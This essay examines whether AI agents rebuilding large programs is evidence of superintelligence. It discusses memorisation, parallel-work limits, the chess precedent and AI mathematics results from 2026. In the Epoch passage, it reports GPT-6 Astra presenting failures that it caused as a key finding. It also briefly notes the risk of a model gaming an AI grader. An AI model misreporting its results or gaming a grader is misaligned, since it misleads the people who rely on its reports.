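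Newer models may memorize more. In November 2026 the security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5.2 on fixing real programs. It reports in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* that it removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had memorized the original fix in training. But a fix is usually short, which makes it much easier to memorize than a program of 16,000 lines.

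The most direct evidence about whole programs comes from Epoch AI, which checked for signs that models had memorised MirrorCode's target programs. The agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did, which would be unlikely if they were mainly reciting memorised code. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, and expects the same abilities to carry over to programs the models have never seen.

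The screen cannot rule out help from vaguer memories. A model that cannot recite a line of gotree might still remember how such programs usually store an evolutionary tree, which would save it some design work. This kind of memory would be hard to distinguish from ordinary expertise, because a programmer who has spent years on biological software remembers the same sort of thing.

Changing the programming language is another way to test for memorisation. Gotree is written in Go, and the current version of MirrorCode generally has agents write each program once in Go and once in Ada, a rarely used language that models have seen relatively little of. Agents cannot paste remembered Go code into an Ada program. If they did far worse in Ada, that would suggest they had been copying from memory, although they might simply be bad at Ada. If they did nearly as well, they could not be relying on word-for-word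 recall, but they might still be translating a design they remembered. The evidence so far is against word-for-word recall. In a passage that Clark quotes, Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, for $100 to $400.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with ProgramBench, forbidding models to use the original program's language. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2 percent for all three GPT models, and hardly changed for the rest. Memorization could explain the fall but not easily the rise. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at choosing a language, so the rule sometimes pushed them towards one that suited them better. The share of programs written in Python rose from 36 to 51 percent.

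Press (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, argues more simply that the models cannot have memorised the answers, because scores on the benchmark started at about zero. This is convincing evidence that they hadn't memorised complete programs, but less convincing evidence that they hadn't memorised parts of them, because the same models passed many of the individual tests. The argument also doesn't cover the newer models that now score much higher.

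Having read the code may also help less than one might expect. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* compares the problem to the "reversal curse", the finding that a model which has learned a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. For example, a model may be able to name an actor's mother but be unable to name the actor when given his mother's name. Similarly, a model that has read a program's code may still be unable to recover that code from the program's output.

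Together, this evidence suggests that memory helps the agents somewhat but doesn't explain most of their success. It probably helps most with famous programs, whose code people have copied, discussed and explained widely online. Those programs also get the most news coverage when an AI rebuilds them.

### What copying does not save

An agent that rebuilds a program such as gotree without its source code still has to design the program. It can see the original's output but not how the code produces it, so it has to choose the data structures, divide the program into parts and decide how the parts will work together. These choices can matter even when the output is the same. For example, two programs might sort a hundred names into the same order, though one holds the whole list in memory and the other keeps most of it on disk. With ten billion names, the first might crash.

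In one way, copying a program exactly is harder than creating it. The original team could drop or change a feature that was too difficult, and nobody would have called the result wrong. The copier has to reproduce even the original team's mistakes, such as a number rounded incorrectly. This can require work that the original team never had to do, such as finding out why one command prints an extra space.

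This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rebuilding a program is mere transcription. But it isn't enough to defend premise 2, because it concerns how much design work remains. The copier still skips the years spent finding out what users want, and the 600 years include that time.

### Software with no original

If having an existing program to copy matters a lot, AI should speed up work on new software less than it speeds up copying. MirrorCode itself is an example, because it was new software when Adamczewski wrote it. Asked on the podcast how much AI had sped up his work, he guessed about twofold but said he was very uncertain. When copying gotree, the AI was 6 to 49 times as fast as an engineer.

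This is a loose comparison. Adamczewski himself pointed out that people are bad at estimating such speedups, and he was working alongside the AI rather than handing over the whole job. He also made his guess with earlier models. Still, the difference is large and in the expected direction. His colleague Greg Burnham, who was building a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, said that the bottleneck was thinking of suitable problems, and that AI was not very good at this.

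Other projects from 2026 suggest a bigger speedup. *Import AI 478* also describes a coding model that one researcher at the startup Mirendil trained from scratch in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing power. Clark thinks such a project would have needed a team of ten or more a year earlier. The researcher had no reference program to match. The prototype operating system that one engineer built in eight days with more than 1,000 agents was not meant to copy any single program either. But both projects produced new examples of familiar kinds of software, and a person decided what to make in each case.

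The models seem to be weakest at working out what to make. Cognition found that they have trouble inferring what users want even when changing existing programs, where the surrounding code provides more hints than a new product would. Research is a more extreme case, since nobody knows in advance what the right answer looks like. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) tested AI with a new evaluation called InnovationEval, and the early evidence was that it cannot yet automate this research.

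### From translation to invention

Software tasks differ in how much the AI has to decide for itself. It decides least when translating a program into another programming language, because it has the full source code. It decides most when inventing a product that people choose to use, because it has at most a vague idea of what they might like.

This scale only roughly follows difficulty. Translating a large old program is at the bottom but can be very hard, so a model can fail at it and still succeed at something further up. Vals AI's *Code Migration* tests AI on moving existing programs to new languages, including from COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still use, to Java. The best model listed, GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.7 percent, at about $44 per test.

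| Task | What the AI starts with | What it has to decide | Results in 2026 | Evidence that success would give for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a program | Source code | How to express the same steps in another language | Bun, 500,000 lines, in under two weeks; 67.7% on Code Migration | Almost none |
| Rebuilding a program from its behaviour | A program it can run, documentation, sometimes tests | The whole internal design | Gotree nearly perfect (Opus 4.7); 38 of 200 ProgramBench programs perfect (Fable 5.2) | Little for small programs, more for very large ones |
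| Building to a written standard | The standard, often with tests | The design, and what unclear passages mean | FastRender displays many pages, with faults | Somewhat more |
| Inventing a product that people adopt | At most a vague request | What to make, for whom, and when to give up on an idea | Few clear cases without a person choosing the goal | The most, if it happens repeatedly |

The last column depends on how often less capable systems succeed. Opus 4.7 nearly reproduced gotree, and its successors have since overtaken it on almost everything, so systems well short of superintelligence can rebuild a program of that size. Rebuilding FFmpeg or Chrome from behaviour alone would be better evidence of superintelligence, because no existing system seems close to doing so. But it wouldn't show whether the AI could have come up with the idea of a video converter or a browser.

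Premise 2 is most nearly true at the top of the scale, where an AI invents a product. The AI would have to find out what people wanted, try designs that failed and respond to complaints, so the labour people spend on similar products would be a reasonable measure of what it had done. But one popular product would be weak evidence that the AI was good at inventing. Suppose one new app in 500 becomes popular, whoever makes it. An AI that released 1,000 apps would then have an 86 percent chance of at least one success, even if it were no better at inventing than the average developer. Such successes will become more common as software gets cheaper to produce.

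Adoption can also depend on somebody else's invention. Compaq's portable computer brought in more than $150 million in sales in its first year, according to the Computer History Museum's *Compaq Portable*, but people bought it largely because it ran the software they already used on IBM's machine. A better test would measure what share of an AI's products caught on, leaving out those that mainly replace an existing product. If an AI released ten such products and people were still using six of them a year later, that would be hard to attribute to luck or copying.

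## Speed, number of copies and depth of thought

Even after a discount for copying, AI agents may rebuild a program tens of times faster than people could. A project can finish early because each worker is fast or because there are many of them, and neither requires anyone to think more deeply than a competent engineer. This is an objection to premise 3 of the compression argument, which is that only superhuman intelligence could work so fast.

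### Thirteen thousand engineers for four weeks

Suppose that AI agents finish in four weeks a program that would take people 1,000 person-years. At 52 weeks to the year, the number of engineers with the same output is

1,000 × 52 / 4 = 13,000.

If each agent works ten times as fast as an engineer, 1,300 agents are enough.

Ten times human speed is a reasonable assumption. An engineer works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours and needs to be only 2.4 times as fast while working. On Epoch AI's estimates, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree between 24 and 204 times as fast as an engineer in calendar time. Cursor had more than 1,300 agents working on its browser at once. A large company could also afford this. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour, and at that price 1,300 agents would cost about $16 million for the four weeks. If an engineer costs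 $200,000 a year, the human version would cost $200 million.

This arithmetic assumes that the work divides perfectly and that no agent ever waits for another. No real project is like that.

### Steps that have to follow one another

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a graph of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are complete. The critical path is the chain of steps that takes the longest. When agents build a database, for example, they have to decide how to store tables before they can write the code that searches them, and they have to get that code working before they can make it fast. Other agents can write the import tools and the manual in the meantime, but they can't shorten that chain.

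In four weeks, an agent working at ten times human speed can do only 40 weeks of an engineer's sequential work. If the critical path, the longest series of steps that must be done in order, would take an engineer 30 weeks, 1,300 ordinary agents might finish in time. If it would take two years, they would need more than ten weeks, and adding another million agents would not help. To finish in four weeks, they would have to work 26 times as fast as people or find a shorter critical path, perhaps by choosing at the start a design that a human team would reach on its third attempt. Finding a shorter path would suggest better thinking, unless the agents knew the right design from an existing program.

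Some steps take just as long however fast the developer thinks. If a project requires two three-week user trials, one after the other, nobody can finish it in four weeks without skipping one.

The length of the critical path therefore matters more to premise 3 than the number of person-years, but announcements of AI projects hardly ever mention it. The time the original team took is an upper limit on that length, but a very loose one for a rebuild, because the agents don't have to wait years for complaints or new hardware.

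The computer designer Gene Amdahl described a related limit in 1967, for computers with many processors. If a share *s* of the work has to happen one step at a time, and *n* workers divide the rest evenly, then

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

The speedup stays below 1/*s* however large *n* becomes. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies Amdahl's law to AI agents and gives the example of a 5 percent serial share, which limits the speedup to 20 times. If each agent worked at ten times human speed, the agents together would be at most 200 times as fast as one engineer, and the 1,000 person-years of work would take them at least five years.

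Amdahl's formula sets a stricter limit than the critical path because it assumes that no other work gets done during the serial steps. On that assumption, the number of agents needed for the four-week project rises steeply with the amount of serial work.

| Serial work, at an engineer's pace | Agents needed to finish in four weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 1,300 |
| 20 weeks | About 2,600 |
| 30 weeks | About 5,200 |
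| 39 weeks | About 52,000 |
| 40 weeks or more | No number is enough |

Forty weeks is less than 0.1% of 1,000 person-years. This counts in favour of premise 3, since numbers alone can shorten a project this much only if the work divides extraordinarily well.

### How agents divide one program

Dividing the work also creates more work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the colleagues who train them, and everyone has more people to consult. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 844,350 for 1,300.

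Training is much less of a problem for AI. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies of a model can start with the same knowledge as the old ones and read the same records of earlier work. Communication is still a problem. Wilson Lin of Cursor describes an early attempt in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, which a lock allowed only one agent to change at a time. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. They also tended to make small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the difficult parts. After Cursor separated planners from workers, the workers no longer had to consult one another, and hundreds of agents could work on the same program.

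Shared tests and version control replace most of the conversation a human team would need. An agent that changes the date code can run the other 1,299 agents' tests instead of asking them whether their parts still work. If two agents change the same lines, the version-control software won't merge their work until one of them reconciles the two versions. This works well when the program consists of parts with clear boundaries. For example, one agent can rewrite how a database stores its records as long as other parts can still save and fetch them the same way. It works badly when all the agents are stuck on one bug, as Carlini's 16 agents were when they reached the Linux kernel.

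Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for something like Brooks's law among agents by having teams of one to 32 build eight web applications. Token use per agent was usually lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising with team size, so a single agent was cheapest. The experiment measured cost, and a customer in a hurry might still pay for a larger team.

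### What more agents add

Anthropic has come closest to testing a team as large as the one in the example. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem again in 28.7 hours, after dozens of agents had taken 11 days to do it the first time. One agent led the other 999, and no researcher steered them. The agents shared their work through version control and a database, and a grader checked each proof.

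The new run was about nine times as fast as the first, but having more agents probably explains only part of this. The new run used a third as many output tokens and produced about three times as many per hour, which together account for the ninefold speedup. Having more agents most directly explains the rise in tokens per hour. The saving in tokens more likely came from a newer model and from the 47 proved lemmas (intermediate results) that the researchers supplied from the earlier proof. Going from dozens of agents to 1,000 may therefore have made the work only about three times as fast.

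Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which running ten times as many agents achieves only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes". Ord still sees speed as a good reason to use swarms. In his example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent for the same result, but could in theory finish in half the time.

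Human teams step on one another's toes too, so the fair comparison is between a team of people and a team of agents. Suppose that 50 engineers would need 20 years for the 1,000 person-years. Finishing in four weeks is 260 times as fast. If each agent works at ten times human speed, the agents still need 26 times as much from teamwork as the 50 engineers get. With perfect division of labour, that takes 50 × 26 = 1,300 agents. If both teams lose output at Ord's rates, it takes

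50 × 26^(1/λ) agents, where 10^λ is between 3 and 5,

or between about 5,300 and 46,000. This stretches a rule from small swarms a long way, and a program that divides neatly might need fewer. The lower figure is within the range of existing swarms, since OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one problem.

The results also depend heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 set-ups. Teams did up to 80.8 percent better on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, but 39 to 70 percent worse on planning problems in which each step limits the next. Extra agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. However, Kim and colleagues gave each team no more total computing power than a single agent, so each member had less.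 A company that can pay to run 1,300 agents, each with as much computing power as the single agent had, might do considerably better.

Extra agents can make a group's judgement worse. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to agree on a decision. The evidence shared by all four pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them knew the facts that favoured the right one. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents managed about 85 percent, so a better model greatly reduced the problem.

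### Whether great speed is already superintelligence

Defenders of premise 3 can accept this arithmetic and reply that it describes a superintelligence. By Bostrom's definition, a system can be a speed superintelligence even if it only has thoughts that a person could have, as long as it has them much faster. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* even sets the standard at what "a typical human mind can do". A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects, and the definition allows each of them to be ordinary. On this view, objecting that every agent is only a competent engineer is like denying that a brain is intelligent because none of its neurons is.

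They can add that one form of superintelligence could lead to the others. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks the forms differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each is best at, but have the same "indirect reach". For example, a million fast engineers who can't solve a problem might eventually build a system that can solve it.

The defenders are right that a superintelligence need not think more deeply than a person. But the speed definition covers everything a human intellect can do, so a system that is fast only at software doesn't qualify. Suppose an AI could do everything a person can, but worked a thousand times faster only on programs, because tests can check them within seconds, and at an ordinary pace in medicine or diplomacy. It would be a speed superintelligence only in software.

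Even within software, giving agents more time can show whether they lack abilities that an engineer has. Agents with the full range of an engineer's abilities might need longer for hard jobs, but they would eventually finish whatever an engineer can. Agents that stall however long they run therefore lack something that speed can't supply. Carlini's agents stalled in this way on Linux's 16-bit start-up code. Later models presumably get further before they stall.

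The collective definition compares a system with the best that exist now, which in software include companies with more than 13,000 engineers. The four-week team does the work of 13,000. Such a company probably couldn't finish the project in four weeks, because 13,000 people would spend much of that time working out who should do what. The agents therefore have an advantage in speed and coordination. But the definition also requires an advantage across many domains, and the project covers only one.

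Some critics go further and deny that speed has much to do with intelligence. The computer scientist Wilks (2019) found it difficult to see how running faster makes a program more intelligent, partly because enough parallel processing can always make it run faster. But parallel processing can't shorten a series of steps in which each depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner.

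Companies already sell this more valuable kind of speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. If every step on the critical path were the model's own thinking, four weeks at top speed would cover 100 weeks of steps instead of 40. Tests would still take as long to run as before.

It is still unclear whether a speed superintelligence would outperform the best humans, as the usual definition of superintelligence requires. An average person with ten thousand years to think about physics might discover general relativity or might keep returning to the same ideas. If extra time can make up for a lack of depth, a fast enough ordinary mind is superintelligent in every important sense. Otherwise, some results will remain out of reach for ordinary minds, however fast or numerous they are.

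### Results that ordinary agents could not produce

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding more agents is useful for speed but much less so for solving harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly. The evidence is slightly more favorable to large groups of agents than he suggests.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Five agents that shared their findings solved games as often as 33 that worked alone. One game defeated single agents in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it 65 percent of the time. (Sixty-four failures are compatible with a solo success rate of up to about 4.6 percent. At that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21 percent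 of the time, so sharing clearly helped.)

On 21 of the 25 games, however, no team of five ever succeeded. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve the games easily, so using a better model worked where adding four copies had not. Nobody has reported trying 1,000 copies of Sonnet 4.6, which might have solved a few more. The newer models' success isn't a sign of superhuman depth, because people can solve these games too.

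A group can also beat the best human result without any brilliant members. In another of Park and colleagues' experiments, agents tried to make the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy. The best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. Agents working alone got no lower than 3,160, but a team of four reached 1,957 in 96 hours by improving on one another's discoveries. The agents had an exact score for every attempt. On tasks with less reliable feedback, two agents working together did no better than two working separately.

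Suppose an ordinary agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding the idea that solves a problem. In 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95 percent, and the group solves the problem if it can identify the right idea by testing. No number of attempts is enough if the chance is practically zero, or if nobody can tell the right idea from the wrong ones. Many ordinary agents could not produce a result that depends on such an idea. In software, an example might be a method that halves the size of video files at the same quality, after specialists had spent years failing to find one. A thousand more features would not be such a result, however quickly they were produced.

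One way to tell whether a result required depth of thought is to run the project again with a weaker model and far more copies of it. If the weaker team gets closer to the result as it grows, enough copies could have produced it. If the team makes no progress at any size while a few copies of the stronger model succeed, the difference is depth. Taelin's experience with HVM5 was a small, informal version of this test. Two models worked on his simplified program for eight hours without finding the optimisation that Fable 5 found in two hours. A result would show superhuman depth only if capable people had also tried hard, with the same tools and tests, and failed.

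OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow is a better candidate than any of the rebuilt programs. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest…* (2026), the agents needed less than four days for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. For 10,000 agents, that is about 100 agent-years of work. If each agent works at ten times human speed, it equals 1,000 person-years, the same amount of labour as in the invented project. It isn't certain how much of the central idea was the agents' own. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

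At ten times human speed, an agent can do only about five weeks of sequential thinking in 88 hours. If the proof needed years of ideas that each built on the last, no number of ordinary mathematicians working at that speed could have found it in time. But if the agents tried thousands of routes at once and one happened to be short, ordinary ability might have been enough. An expert could check the agents' logs to see how long the successful chain of reasoning was and whether any step in it was surprising.

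## Whether skill at software shows general intelligence

Premise 4 of the compression argument is that skill at software indicates general ability. If it is false, an AI that programs better and thinks more deeply about programming than any human team could still be much less capable in other fields. People have previously taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and they turned out to be wrong.

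### What chess was supposed to show

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They had good reason to think so. A chess position typically allows about 30 moves, so there are about 30⁶, or 729 million, ways to play the next six moves. The computers of 1958 were far too slow to search them all, so a strong program seemed to need something like a person's sense of which few moves are worth considering.

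In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ over six games. It examined about 200 million positions a second. A machine could evidently make up for poor judgement by searching enough positions. But Deep Blue ran on chips designed for chess, grandmasters had helped to tune its rules for judging positions, and it could not play even draughts.

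Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Kasparov might well be a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". (Language models later unsettled him again. In 2023 he said that he found their progress terrifying.)

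### When moving the goalposts is fair

People who accept premise 4 often reply that sceptics change their criteria once AI meets them. Scientific American similarly observes that people keep changing their definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines master new skills.

The complaint is fair against someone who dismisses a task only because a machine has done it. But people who changed their minds about chess had a better reason. A machine that could do nothing else beat the world champion, which is about the most direct evidence possible that chess doesn't require general intelligence.

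By the same standard, someone who doubts that skill at software shows general intelligence should be able to name a system that programs very well but is bad at nearly everything else. None of the leading coding agents is like this, because the models inside them can also translate novels, answer legal questions and prove theorems. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on Auden's list, and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months.

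The chess precedent is therefore weaker evidence against premise 4 than it first seems. It still gives us reason to distrust our intuitions about which tasks need general intelligence, since some of the people who had thought hardest about the question were wrong about chess. A system can also have broad abilities without being equally good at everything. A model that was superhuman at software and about as good as a competent professional at law and medicine would be neither a savant nor a superintelligence.

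### Why software is favourable ground

Software may be unusually easy for AI to excel at because computers can check so much of the work. During training, a model makes many attempts at a programming problem, a computer tests each one without anyone having to read the code, and the training process adjusts the model to make successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Suppose a company wants to train an AI on a million graded attempts at programming problems. If each test takes a second, 1,000 machines can grade them all in about 17 minutes. If the attempts were history essays and an expert needed half an hour for each, grading them would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. A second AI could grade the essays much faster, but the first might then learn to write whatever the second wrongly rewards.

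Tests also help while an agent is working. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time. Without any checks, the chance that the whole project is right is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

Now suppose that a test catches every mistake and the agent gets one more try at each step. A step then goes wrong only if both tries fail, which happens 0.04 percent of the time, and the chance of success is

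0.9996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

The model is equally able in both cases. Someone who saw it succeed at the second project and expected it to succeed at a similarly long project without tests would usually be wrong.

A large experiment with AI scientists fits this account. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents run by 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. Most of the studies were about small language models, so agents could check the results by running code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that the agents checked results reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

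Automatic checks are not enough, however. An agent can measure whether a new way of training AI works, much as a programmer can test software. But when Owen had recent models look for a new training technique, their best attempts produced only 15 percent of the improvement from one that people had devised, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This may be partly because each check was slow and expensive compared with a software test, and the agents also had to think of ideas worth checking.

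If AI has succeeded at software mostly because computers can check the work, it should also do very well in other fields where they can, and less well elsewhere. Mathematics is the obvious field in which to test this.

### Mathematics in 2026

In January 2026, Jeremy Avigad, a professor of mathematics and philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, was still telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. In a November talk, *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026), he recalled this under the heading "Ancient History".

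In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. According to Fortune (2026), mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis.

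OpenAI released the largest batch on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved 63 percent of the problems completely and special cases of another 27 percent. One paper proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a whole strip of the region where they could lie. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, though OpenAI says that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure.

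djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Even if every six months had matched half of that record year, 32 would be sixteen times the old pace.

Selection makes these totals look slightly more impressive than they are. OpenAI's model had about 4,000 problems to work on, so the 372 are roughly 9 percent. A mathematician who settled 9 percent of the major problems put to her, at three hours each, would be the most successful in history, but nobody could count on her to solve any particular one.

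Counterexamples, which can be easy to check once found, were a minority of the AI results in two counts, although people often suspect that AI mostly finds them. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade.

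These results show that the leading models are skilled at more than software. They also fit the theory that AI excels where computers can check the work, since a program like Lean can check a proof. But only 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean. The rest are in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can certify, yet by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs and repaired 14, under 5 percent of the total. The models seem to have learned to judge arguments reasonably well even without a checker. A proof in prose is still much closer to a program than a diagnosis or a legal strategy is, because experts who read it carefully nearly always end up agreeing on whether it is right.

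### Ord and Patel on proof

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and sometimes invent the concepts needed to ask them. In the early nineteenth century, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries of the solutions to equations, which led to the concept of a group. Before then, nobody could have stated the problem of classifying finite simple groups. Ord writes that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or found profound new fields.

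The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this passage in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and largely accepts it, agreeing that coming up with group theory matters far more than settling one more conjecture. But he finds it startling that, if Ord is right, AI has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without being able to ask powerful questions. Patel thinks solving well-defined problems will be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

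Patel's reply is persuasive about how much AI could achieve, but it counts against premise 4. If an AI can solve a problem of this kind without the ability to ask good questions, solving it is poor evidence that the AI has that ability. Hofstadter had already concluded that playing chess well is poor evidence of deep thought.

Ord's side of the argument has a weakness too. There is very little evidence that AI can come up with new questions or start profound new fields, but that isn't good evidence that it can't. The companies mostly gave their models existing problems, so there has been little opportunity to see what questions the models would generate. It can also take decades to find out whether a new field is profound.

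Proving and inventing also overlap somewhat, because a hard proof often needs a new idea. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, thinks that OpenAI's papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use in many ways once they understood them. However, according to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The result still surprised specialists. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. An AI can evidently achieve a lot by combining known methods, and much human mathematics works this way too.

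Avigad worries that AI's success at proving theorems distracts people from everything else it could do for mathematics. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he argues for a broader and more optimistic view of how mathematicians could work with AI. His point also applies to premise 4, since a field's most measurable activity tends to get the most publicity, and outsiders can easily mistake it for the whole field.

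### Where the same models fall short

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, much of which no program can check. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders judged the results by the criteria Epoch AI uses for its employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

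In the tests reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because they may have met mainly the easier criteria. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. In another task, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart.

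The experiment's code ran and would have passed a software test, but a competent researcher would have wondered why so many answers were blank.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models that took the test in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking their own work. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

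Epoch AI employs designers as well as researchers, and probably few of them could do all 11 tasks as well as the colleague who normally does each one. A model that fails the test could therefore still be as capable as an ordinary professional. Failure is much better evidence against superintelligence, which should beat the specialists at nearly everything. Models may soon catch up, though. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

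Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients paid professionals to do, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People then judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index first appeared, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 4.8. Later models presumably do better. Yet Fable 5 could already write a simple kernel in 38 minutes while failing to match the professionals on about five projects in six.

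### Whether abilities go together

Premise 4 requires only that skill at software be a good guide to a model's other abilities, not that the model be equally good at everything. Psychologists use a general factor of intelligence to summarise how human abilities tend to go together, and AI models show a similar pattern. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between them: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The abilities tested are therefore closely related, though no single scale captured them all.

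Skill at software is not a precise measure of general ability, because the best models of 2026 have different strengths. A model can be ahead overall but behind in software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares scores on Epoch AI's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but it scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1 and six below its own score in mathematics. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but call it bad at software engineering.

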